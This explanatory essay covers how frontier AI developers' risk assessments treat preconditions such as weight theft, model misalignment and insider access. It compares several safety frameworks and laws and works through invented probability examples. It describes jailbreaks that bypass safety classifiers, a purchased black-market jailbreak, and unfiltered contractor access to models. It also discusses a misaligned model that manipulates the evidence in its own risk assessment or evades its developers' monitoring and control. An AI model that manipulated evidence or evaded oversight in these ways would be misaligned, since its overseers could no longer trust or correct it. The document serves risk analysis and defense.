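# Preconditions in frontier AI risk assessments: how chained risks are estimated, discounted and checked

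## What a precondition does to a risk rating

In a frontier AI risk assessment, the developer of a highly capable AI model estimates how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe and defends the estimate. Much of the defense concerns preconditions, the events that would have to happen first. In February 2026, Anthropic considered whether someone might buy a black-market method of bypassing the protections on its Claude models and use it to build a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) dismisses this possibility in one sentence: "We think the conjunction of these events is unlikely."

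A jailbreak (a way of writing requests that makes a model answer what it would normally refuse) would have to work across the whole subject without making the answers much worse, and Anthropic's testers had found few that did. The seller would have to offer it only to people who would keep it from Anthropic, which pays up to $45,000 for such discoveries. The would-be weapon maker would have to be among those few buyers and accept the extra risk of detection that comes with the purchase. Anthropic doesn't assign a probability to any of these events. Its reasoning is sound to the extent that requiring one more event can never raise a probability. How far it lowers the probability depends on how unlikely each event is once the others have happened, and the reader has only Anthropic's judgment on that.

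A precondition is an event that must happen before a harmful scenario can proceed. A chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed, and routes are different chains that lead to the same harm. The black-market purchase is one of eight routes on Anthropic's list.

### What a rating is, and who uses it

Anthropic writes its risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. In February, it planned to publish a report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it runs only internally, and weighs what the models can do against the safeguards around them. Safeguards are measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as training a model to refuse, using classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, and monitoring what users do.

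These assessments end in a rating of a few words for each category. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by an AI model "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It rated automated research "very low" and novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". For known weapons, the rating covered both marginal risk, meaning what Anthropic's models add to the risk other developers already cause, and absolute risk, meaning the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

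Anthropic concluded from these ratings that its continued development and deployment of AI pass a cost-benefit test for society. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August 2026 report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

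The phrase "very low but not negligible" goes back at least to a trial run reported in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant that the models pose no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. This defines "very low" in terms of "significant", which is also a matter of degree. A rating also depends on how far the developer trusts its own argument. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from very low to low to allow for uncertainty, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

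Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adopt that definition for AI and conclude that a model's score on a capability test is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. Assessors often miss this. The same goes for uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task, or at a harmless stand-in for it, with the model than without. However large the uplift, it causes no harm if the people who would misuse the model can never access it. A risk estimate therefore has to follow the chain of steps from uplift to harm, and preconditions such as access to the model are part of that chain.

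### Theft, misalignment and insiders

Three preconditions turn up again and again in these assessments.

Someone may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's classifiers or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. Theft therefore removes most of the safeguards at once. In one of the routes on Anthropic's list, the thief releases a version without safeguards and someone else uses it, so the person who does the harm does not have to be capable of the theft.

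One precondition is that the model is misaligned, meaning that its computation pushes towards actions its developers and users would reject. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026), quotes the definition Anthropic adopted in August 2026. A computation counts as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for the model, and if it could plausibly influence the output. The output may still look harmless. This precondition matters because a misaligned model can be the harmful actor without any human attacker, and it already has whatever access the developer gave it.

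How broadly a developer defines this precondition affects the rating. Anthropic's sabotage scenario in February included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes settings, but thezvi reads the August version as leaving them out. A narrower precondition is less probable, almost by definition, but mistakes can still cause harm, so they need to be assessed as a separate route to harm.

The last of the three is an insider, an employee, contractor or partner with legitimate access to the developer's systems. An insider is already past barriers that an outsider would have to cross one at a time. The group can also be large. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms, and Anthropic later wrote that a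 malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Anthropic had a model search the old conversations and staff read the suspicious ones, and they found no clearly concerning misuse.

### The chain rule

The mathematics that connects preconditions to a rating fits on one line. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The conditional probability P(B given A) is the probability of B in cases where A has happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that A is the theft of a model's weights within a year, with probability 0.05. B is someone using the stolen model in a serious attempt to build a weapon, with probability 0.2 given the theft. C is that attempt causing mass casualties, with probability 0.1 given both A and B. In a thousand versions of the coming year, thieves would get the weights in 50, a serious attempt would follow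 in 10 of those 50, and one of the 10 would cause mass casualties. The probability of the whole chain is therefore 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

The rule holds for any events, independent or not, as long as the earlier steps have a nonzero probability. P(B given A) means P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying it by P(A) gives P(A and B). Likewise, P(C given A and B) means P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B), so multiplying it by P(A and B) gives P(A and B and C). If a chained estimate is too low, the mistake is therefore in the probabilities used or in the omission of other routes to the outcome, rather than in the multiplication.

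An easy mistake is to reuse a probability that was estimated for a different situation. For example, the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards might be 1 in 50 for an ordinary customer. It should be close to 1 for a thief running the weights on private hardware, who has hardly any safeguards left to get past. An assessor who uses the customer's figure in the theft chain makes that chain look about fifty times less likely than it is, and checking the multiplication won't reveal the error. Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook this kind of dependence, where one event changes the probability of another.

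Missing routes are harder to spot, because readers have no number to question. The chain rule gives the probability of only one route to a harm. The harm is at least as probable as its most likely route, and usually more probable, but leaving a route out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Anthropic's contractor platforms are an example. The company said in August that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and The Next Web reports that Anthropic then retroactively raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. The original rating would have missed this route even if every estimate in the report had been right.

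People disagree about whether a list of pathways can ever be good enough. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section titled "Threat modeling is sufficient", which defends its list of eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe. thezvi thinks the list is useful and even necessary, but denies that addressing those eight pathways addresses the others. Anthropic chose the eight and then worked on them, so its success there is weak evidence about a pathway it never thought of. That seems right, and the contractor episode supports it, but an assessor still can't tell from it how much to add for unknown pathways.

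### Discount, assume or exclude

Given a precondition, an assessor can do three things with it. To discount it is to multiply the risk by the precondition's probability. To assume it is to treat it as having happened and estimate only what follows. To exclude it is to leave the scenario out of scope. The stolen-weights chain comes out differently each time. Suppose the assessor calls anything below 1 in 500 a year "very low", anything from there to 1 in 100 "low", and anything higher "moderate":

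| Treatment of the theft | Calculation | Result | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | Very low |
| Assume | 0.2 × 0.1 | 1 in 50 | Moderate |
| Exclude | none | no figure | None; other routes alone set the overall rating |

The facts about the model, the thieves and the weapon are the same in every row. Assuming the theft happens gives an estimate 20 times higher than discounting for its probability, because the ratio between the two estimates is 1 divided by that probability. The choice of treatment therefore matters more when a developer is more confident in its security.

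Anthropic uses all three treatments within a few pages of its February report. It discounts the risk in the theft scenarios on the grounds that most attackers would find the weights very hard to steal. It assumes the precondition is met for its weaker models, which it keeps under a lighter set of protections called ASL-2. It argues that these models add little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to the people it worries about. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers when it describes its security as enough to make theft difficult for most attackers. Anthropic had widened an exclusion of this kind in its security standard in May 2025, according to its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Since the change, it has excluded sophisticated insiders generally, along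 with any insider whom a state has compromised.

Discounting is the only treatment that estimates how likely the harm is, but its estimate is only as good as the evidence for the precondition's probability. Assuming the precondition gives an upper bound, because the whole chain can't be more likely than its later steps would be once the precondition has happened. If the risk is low even when theft is assumed, there is no need to establish how likely theft is. Anthropic's argument about its weaker models has this form, and is strong provided the claim of limited uplift holds. If the figure is high when the precondition is assumed, it shows how much the risk rating depends on the precondition, but it is not a forecast.

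A security standard can reasonably exclude some attackers, because it has to name the ones it is meant to stop. But a risk rating misleads when people repeat it without the exclusion. "Very low, leaving aside state-backed thieves" is honest and useful. Shortened to "very low", the rating implies that state-backed thieves pose almost no risk, which nobody has shown.

### When a low rating is earned

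Anthropic's treatment of novel weapons shows how much can hang on the way a chain is put into words. A catastrophe would take a well-resourced attempt to design such a weapon, success in developing it, and then its release. Anthropic calls each step plausible but holds that "collectively the whole sequence is highly unlikely". If "plausible" means 30 percent for each step given the ones before, the sequence has a probability of about 1 in 37. If it means 5 percent, the answer is 1 in 8,000. Both are fair uses of the word, and they differ by a factor of more than 200. (Anthropic had separate grounds for its low rating here, since it judged that its best model at the time could not yet help such a project.)

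The writer also chooses how many steps to divide the project into. Three steps at 30 percent each give about 1 in 37, while six steps at 30 percent each give about 1 in 1,400, even though the project is the same. Splitting a step correctly leaves the total unchanged. For example, a 30 percent step might become one of 50 percent and one of 60 percent, whose product is still 30 percent. The finer the steps, the closer to certain each has to be. An assessor who rates every step "unlikely", out of habit or caution, will get a lower rating from a longer list.

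A low rating can therefore mean that the developer has evidence that some step is improbable given everything before it, and has looked hard for other routes. But a rating may also be low because the chain has many steps, uses probabilities taken from easier situations, or leaves out whatever falls outside a convenient scope. Both kinds of rating can be worded identically, so anyone writing or judging an assessment has to work out which kind it contains.

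## How the frameworks treat preconditions

Frontier safety frameworks, meaning developers' published rules like Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, seldom specify whether an assessor should discount, assume or exclude a precondition. The assessor has to infer this from the question the developer must answer, which usually changes partway through the assessment. Developers first decide what a model is capable of, assuming that a bad actor can use it freely. They then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, taking into account how hard it would be to get that access.

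### Thresholds that assume access

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability in each area of risk. High capabilities significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical capabilities create an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

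Neither definition depends on whether the novice or the expert could get past OpenAI's safeguards. Likewise, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using its most capable settings and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should also account for further training. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

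OpenAI used to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. It abandoned that approach in 2025 as "flawed" and now assesses each safeguard separately. One problem with the old approach is that a low score could mean either that the model was weak or that the safeguards had held against those particular questions, and only the first would still protect people if the model were stolen.

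In September 2026, OpenAI classed a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, "with the right tools and access". The classification therefore covers what Astra could do under those conditions, but not how likely anyone dangerous is to have the tools and access.

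Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI must halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework as Astra neared the threshold (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the same month, OpenAI tied the pace of its work to new safeguards (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Assessors who cite the framework should therefore give the version's date.

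OpenAI sets these thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: capability tests can track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI.
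- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI's framework sets no minimum probability for a "plausible" risk, so an assessor can't keep a risk off the list just by showing that its preconditions are unlikely. But preconditions did affect how OpenAI treated nuclear weapons. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a less closely tracked research category, partly because a bomb-maker needs fissile material and specialized equipment, and partly because nobody can fully study the subject outside classified settings.

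Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also starts from what a model could do without safeguards. Its "critical capability levels" are the points at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. For misalignment, Google DeepMind considers whether a model is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that the company couldn't rule out the model undermining human control. This assumes that the model might try to do so. For theft, the company recommends security levels to match capability levels, and doesn't require an estimate of how likely a theft is.

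Meta set a more demanding causal test in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. A model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. A model was high risk if it gave significant uplift but didn't enable a whole scenario. Four of OpenAI's criteria closely resemble Meta's, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence.

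Because of the word "uniquely", Meta's test is good at identifying a model that is a required step in a chain. It is much less sensitive to a model that makes an existing route easier, which is how most people would expect AI to help an attacker. Suppose a group has a 2 percent chance of carrying out an attack without the model and a 20 percent chance with it. The model makes the attack ten times as likely, but a strict reader could deny that it uniquely enables the attack, since the group might have succeeded anyway. If the assessor also counts other companies' models among the alternatives, a model stops being unique as soon as a competitor matches it.

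### Which thieves and insiders the argument must cover

The likelihood of the preconditions starts to matter after a model crosses a threshold, when the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, sets a standard for known chemical and biological weapons. A developer should show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Product surfaces are the apps and interfaces through which customers use a model. An assessment therefore has to cover theft as well as customer use. It may discount the risk from theft if there is evidence that theft is difficult, because the standard concerns how much likelier a catastrophe becomes.

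The reasonable discount depends on who might attempt the theft. For known weapons, Anthropic expects precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel weapons, the developer has to consider well-resourced groups. Anthropic thinks protecting against them would probably take security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND, which should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. At the threshold for automated research, where AI could replace or dramatically speed up top research teams, the argument must cover teams backed by the most powerful states. A low probability of theft by criminals may therefore be good evidence at the known-weapons threshold but nearly useless at the automated-research threshold.

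Anthropic mentions malicious insiders only at the automated-research threshold, where it assumes they are present. A developer should argue that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" wouldn't gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. The assessor can't rely on such people being rare or on the company vetting its staff, and can argue only about the later steps. Anthropic expects the controls to constrain even the chief executive. The 2025 security standard, by contrast, left sophisticated insiders out of scope.

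*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing is about the company's research as a whole and the earlier statement is about a single model.

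Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standard. The next report should therefore address the malicious insider with full access. But Anthropic has not promised to meet that standard. It presents the standards as recommendations for the whole industry and states that it can't commit to following them on its own. Its own plans for this level include researching much stronger security and keeping comprehensive logs of critical development work, which AI would search for concerning behavior by staff and AI systems.

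OpenAI addresses theft and insider threats through security controls. At the High level, it requires strictly limited access to models, multi-factor authentication, continuous monitoring and regular audits, all designed to protect against both external and internal adversaries. It doesn't ask for a probability that an insider will turn malicious. Instead, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges whether the remaining risk is small enough given how well the controls work. In effect, this discounts the risk from insiders by an amount that readers can't see.

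### Two ways to argue about misalignment

Anthropic assumes misalignment when it sets the threshold and lets a developer discount it later. An AI system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". The developer must then argue that the system won't carry out such sabotage. Anthropic accepts that this argument may at first rest mainly on what models can't do. As that becomes harder to defend, the developer also needs evidence about what models tend to do, along with restrictions and monitoring. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic claims separately that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that its measures might well prevent the resulting harm.

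At the automated-research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment. Anthropic advises developers to consider carefully whether a model has manipulated the evidence. If it has, the misalignment that starts the chain also makes the chain look less likely.

OpenAI considers separate safeguards for a malicious user and a misaligned model. Against a malicious user, it can claim that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. It can make five claims about a misaligned model:

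- The model lacks the ability to carry out the harm on its own.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems oversee it well enough to stop the harm.
- It lacks the access or permissions it would need.

OpenAI wants at least one of these claims to cover every plausible known pathway. The assessor's choice of claim determines how the precondition is treated. Evidence that the model has good values is a reason to discount misalignment. Evidence that oversight works is useful even if the assessor assumes the model is misaligned. OpenAI suggests testing oversight directly by having people train an arbitrarily hostile agent, or play the part of one, and seeing whether the monitors catch it. Evidence about oversight is usually easier to check than evidence about values, because building a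 hostile agent is easier than proving that a model has no hidden aims. However, a real misaligned model may not behave like the test agent.

The requirements also differ by area. For High capability in biology and chemistry, OpenAI lists security controls and safeguards against misuse. For cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that is skilled at hacking and can act alone for long periods might defeat its monitoring. For AI self-improvement, it lists only security controls, although a model that combines High capability in any area with long-range autonomy may need a misalignment report. By November 2026, OpenAI was arranging its protections by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* covers sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after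 release.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Even if a theft is certain, it may add little harm when attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Marginal risk takes this into account. For theft, it is:

P(theft) × [P(harm given theft) − P(harm without theft)]

In the invented example used earlier, the chance of theft in a year is 0.05 and the chance of catastrophe after a theft is 0.02. If other developers' models already give attackers a 0.015 chance of causing the same catastrophe, the theft adds only 0.005, and the marginal risk is 0.05 × 0.005, or 1 in 4,000 a year.

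Now suppose attackers have no comparable model yet, and five developers have equally capable models and equally good security. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one developer's weights are stolen is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With the same 0.02 chance of catastrophe after a theft, the risk is about 1 in 220. On the scale used earlier, the marginal risk is "very low" and the absolute risk is "low", although no single developer has worse security in the second case.

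Anthropic used to commit to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. In its original policy, it promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic now argues that a careful developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It must still analyze the absolute risk that remains after its own safeguards, and acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

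If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain the benefits of continuing. It must report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

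OpenAI uses marginal risk for a narrower purpose. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

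The argument for assessing marginal risk is that a decision should depend on what it changes. Withholding a model adds little safety if attackers use another one instead. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and the total risk can be high while each developer truthfully calls its own share low. Commentators have welcomed assessments that give both marginal and total risk, as thezvi did with Anthropic's August report. An assessor who can give only one should say which.

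### What the law adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, companies that sign must develop scenarios for each systemic risk, model the pathways that could lead to it, and estimate its probability and severity in numbers or words. They must also define tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. These tiers must be based on capabilities and can also include risk estimates. The Code therefore requires companies both to describe the chain of events leading to a harm and to measure what the model could do if the earlier steps occurred.

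The Code covers all three preconditions. Signatories must consider model theft as a source of risk, and loss of control is one of four risks they must always assess. Their security goals must also cover insider threats. Signatories may still discount any of these preconditions, since they have to estimate probabilities, but they would struggle to justify leaving one out.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful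 human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Because the definition includes storage, harm from stolen weights can count. "Foreseeable and material" leaves room to discount risks, but the law sets no numerical threshold for when a risk becomes material.

Large developers must also publish how they protect unreleased weights from internal and external parties, and how they manage risks from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

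OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to meet both sets of rules. In it, OpenAI commits to estimating the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is still developing a way to do this for harmful manipulation. The capability tiers for chemical and biological weapons reuse the High and Critical definitions almost word for word, so OpenAI measures capability the same way for both documents.

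The harms at the end of the chain are different, however. In the governance document, OpenAI counts incidents with more than 50 deaths, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A chain is at least as likely to end in more than 50 deaths as in thousands, and may be much more likely. An assessor can't use a probability from one document in the other without adjusting the last step.

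The governance document also has a narrower scope inside the company. It covers externally deployed models, and internal models "in some cases" where the risk comes from getting around oversight. An employee's misuse of an unreleased model seems to fall outside its risk assessment, although OpenAI does screen staff and monitor them for unusual activity. When OpenAI accepts a risk, the document requires it to record the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold, a requirement that would improve almost any assessment. For example, a rating that relies on the weights staying secure would have to state that condition.

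### A high capability and a low risk

A model can be dangerous when skilled people use it and still pose a low overall risk. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, gives an example from Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons, and could save even experts substantial time. It still rated the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", with blocking classifiers, access controls and weight security in place.

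In an invented example, unrestricted access to a model raises the chance that a serious attempt at a weapon succeeds from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, which most people would call a high capability. With safeguards working, the chance that someone makes a serious attempt with the model's full help in a given year is 1 in 200, so the yearly risk of a successful attack through this route is 1 in 2,000. If the safeguards failed and the chance of such an attempt rose to 1 in 5, the risk would be 1 in 50. The rating on the earlier scale would rise from "very low" to "moderate", even though the capability finding would be the same.

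The contractor episode that The Next Web reported followed this pattern. When Anthropic raised its February weapons rating, it had new information about access to its models but not about their capabilities.

The main reason to assume access when testing capability is to avoid a circular argument. A developer that counts its safeguards when measuring danger could conclude that the model is harmless and so doesn't need the safeguards. Assuming access also gives people a worst case to plan for without having to guess how many terrorists might want the model, and it lets developers prepare before there is any record of attacks to estimate from.

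The thresholds are less clear in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It has since revised its automated-research threshold twice. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, so a "High" rating may reflect precaution rather than a demonstrated ability.

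A capability finding is also not enough to decide whether to deploy a model, because the same model poses very different risks behind strong safeguards than on a public download site. Treating the two cases alike would be disproportionate and would hide which safeguard most needs improvement. Discounting solves both problems, but it relies on probabilities that are hard to estimate and usually come from the company that wants to deploy the model. Outsiders often can't examine the defenses on which those probabilities are based.

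An assessor should therefore measure the capability with access assumed, use the result to decide which safeguards the model needs, and only then discount the risk for the preconditions. The published assessment should give the capability finding next to the risk rating, with the preconditions that account for the difference. Anthropic's February report already puts capabilities, mitigations and overall risk under separate headings. But published assessments usually don't indicate how much each precondition lowered the rating.

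The rules give an assessor the following options for each precondition:

| Framework or law | Theft of weights | Misaligned model | Insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Discount; the thief to consider varies by threshold | Assume in the threshold, then discount | Assume for automated research; not named elsewhere |
| OpenAI, Preparedness (April 2025) | Assume full access in tests, then discount for security | Discount or assume, depending on the claim | Discount for security |
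| OpenAI, Governance (May 2026) | Discount for security | Discount | Discount for security; misuse of internal-only models seems excluded |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Discount for security | Assume in the threshold | Discount for security |
| Meta (February 2025) | Discount for security | Exclude | Discount for access limits |
| EU Code (July 2025) | Discount | Discount | Discount |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Discount if not foreseeable and material | Discount if not foreseeable and material | Discount, with a duty to secure weights internally |

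## Drawing the chain: required steps and alternative routes

An assessor can multiply a risk by the probability of a precondition only if the harm can't happen without that precondition. That depends on how the assessor has drawn the chain, and two people who agree on every fact can draw it differently. Engineers have used diagrams for this since the early 1960s, when Bell Labs developed fault trees to study how a missile might launch by accident.

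### Event trees, fault trees and attack trees

An event tree starts with one event and works forward. The tree splits wherever more than one thing could happen next. The probability of a path is the product of the conditional probabilities along it. If the starting event is a theft of model weights, the first split might be whether the thief keeps the copy or publishes it, and the next whether anyone tries to build a weapon with it. Most paths end harmlessly. An event tree is good for finding all the harms that one precondition could lead to, but it leaves out harms that start in some other way.

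An assessor builds a fault tree backward from the harm, asking at each point what would have had to happen just before. Events that are all needed meet at an AND gate, while events that would each be enough alone meet at an OR gate. The assessor keeps going until every branch ends in an event whose probability someone can estimate.

Attack trees, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier popularized in 1999, apply the same gates to a deliberate adversary. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the assessor can mark each branch with the money, skill or equipment it requires. Unlike a faulty machine, an attacker who finds one branch closed will try the next easiest.

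Here is a small fault tree with invented figures. The event at the top is that a would-be weapon maker gets weeks of unblocked help from a protected model within a year. Three routes meet at an OR gate, and each route is an AND gate with two steps:

- **Jailbreak:** the person finds a jailbreak that works across the whole subject (0.04), and it stays open for weeks (0.25).
- **Stolen copy:** someone steals the weights (0.05), and a copy reaches the person (0.1).
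- **Inside job:** the person gets a job that comes with unblocked access (0.1), and nobody notices the misuse for weeks (0.2).

Each second figure is conditional on the first, so the routes have probabilities of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.02. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus that, or about 1 in 29. An assessor who left out the inside job would get about 1 in 67.

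Once the tree is drawn, an assessor can ask three questions about each step. Is it required, or is it only the easiest way, so that something less would also work? Is there another route that avoids it? Does the scenario add any harm beyond what the attacker could already cause with the precondition alone?

### Steps that only look required

Anthropic's February argument about automated research treated full automation as a required step, which it may not be. The danger is that AI speeds up research so much that the balance of power shifts abruptly, or that people lose control of the systems doing the work. Anthropic argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to fully automating research, and on that basis concluded that the risk was low. METR (2026) objected in May that AI research could speed up a great deal before it is fully automated, and that this could contribute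 to the same danger.

METR's example is a laboratory where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyzes the results while people still choose the direction of research. If, to use invented figures, this work takes nine-tenths of a project's time and AI makes it almost instant, the project runs nearly ten times as fast without being fully automated. Showing that full automation is far off therefore doesn't rule out a large speedup. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic was treating a doubling of the pace of AI progress as its early warning, and that can happen while people still direct the research.

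METR also found the evidence about full automation thin. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so sixteen such answers would be compatible with a probability of 1 percent or of 45 percent. Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic followed up with each of them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

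Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thinks this is likely to be right but wants an explicit argument for it, since the test would miss a model that automated some dangerous part of biology before AI research. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic's rating was therefore probably right, but its published argument didn't establish it.

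In its weapons assessment, Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, because the work takes months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on every relevant question, keep working, and leave the answers accurate. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out alone, and says it has no confident view on this. thezvi thinks one conversation could be enough for someone stuck on a particular problem. If so, weeks of help are the most likely route to significant uplift but not a required step, and brief or narrow failures of the safeguards matter more than Anthropic's ranking implies. The classifiers are meant to block short requests too, but Anthropic is less confident in its protection against them.

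Some steps in a chain may already have happened. In Anthropic's chain for novel weapons, the first "individually unlikely" event is a well-resourced attempt to design one. Yet the same section cites credible evidence that secret weapons programs exist, and thezvi infers from this that the first step is probably under way. Anthropic's wording is defensible, because a secret program might not involve a novel weapon. thezvi also points out that the last step, release, can happen by accident, as it has before.

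thezvi quotes figures from the August version of this chain. Each group has a 1 to 10 percent chance of making the attempt, an attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and the weapon then has a 5 to 20 percent chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. The totals thezvi reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, are ten times as high at both ends, which is roughly what ten such groups would produce. The number of groups therefore matters as much as any step, but a reader who sees only a three-step chain won't think to ask about it.

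### Anthropic's list as an OR gate

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's February report lists eight "threat variants", or ways in which someone could get persistent help from a model despite the classifiers. They form an OR gate, because an attacker needs only one of them to work:

| Variant | What it requires | Why Anthropic thought it unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Public jailbreak | A highly effective jailbreak that an internet search would turn up | Anthropic had learned of none since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025 |
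| 2. Private jailbreak | The attacker finds one alone | Extensive testing finds few, and most seem to make the answers worse |
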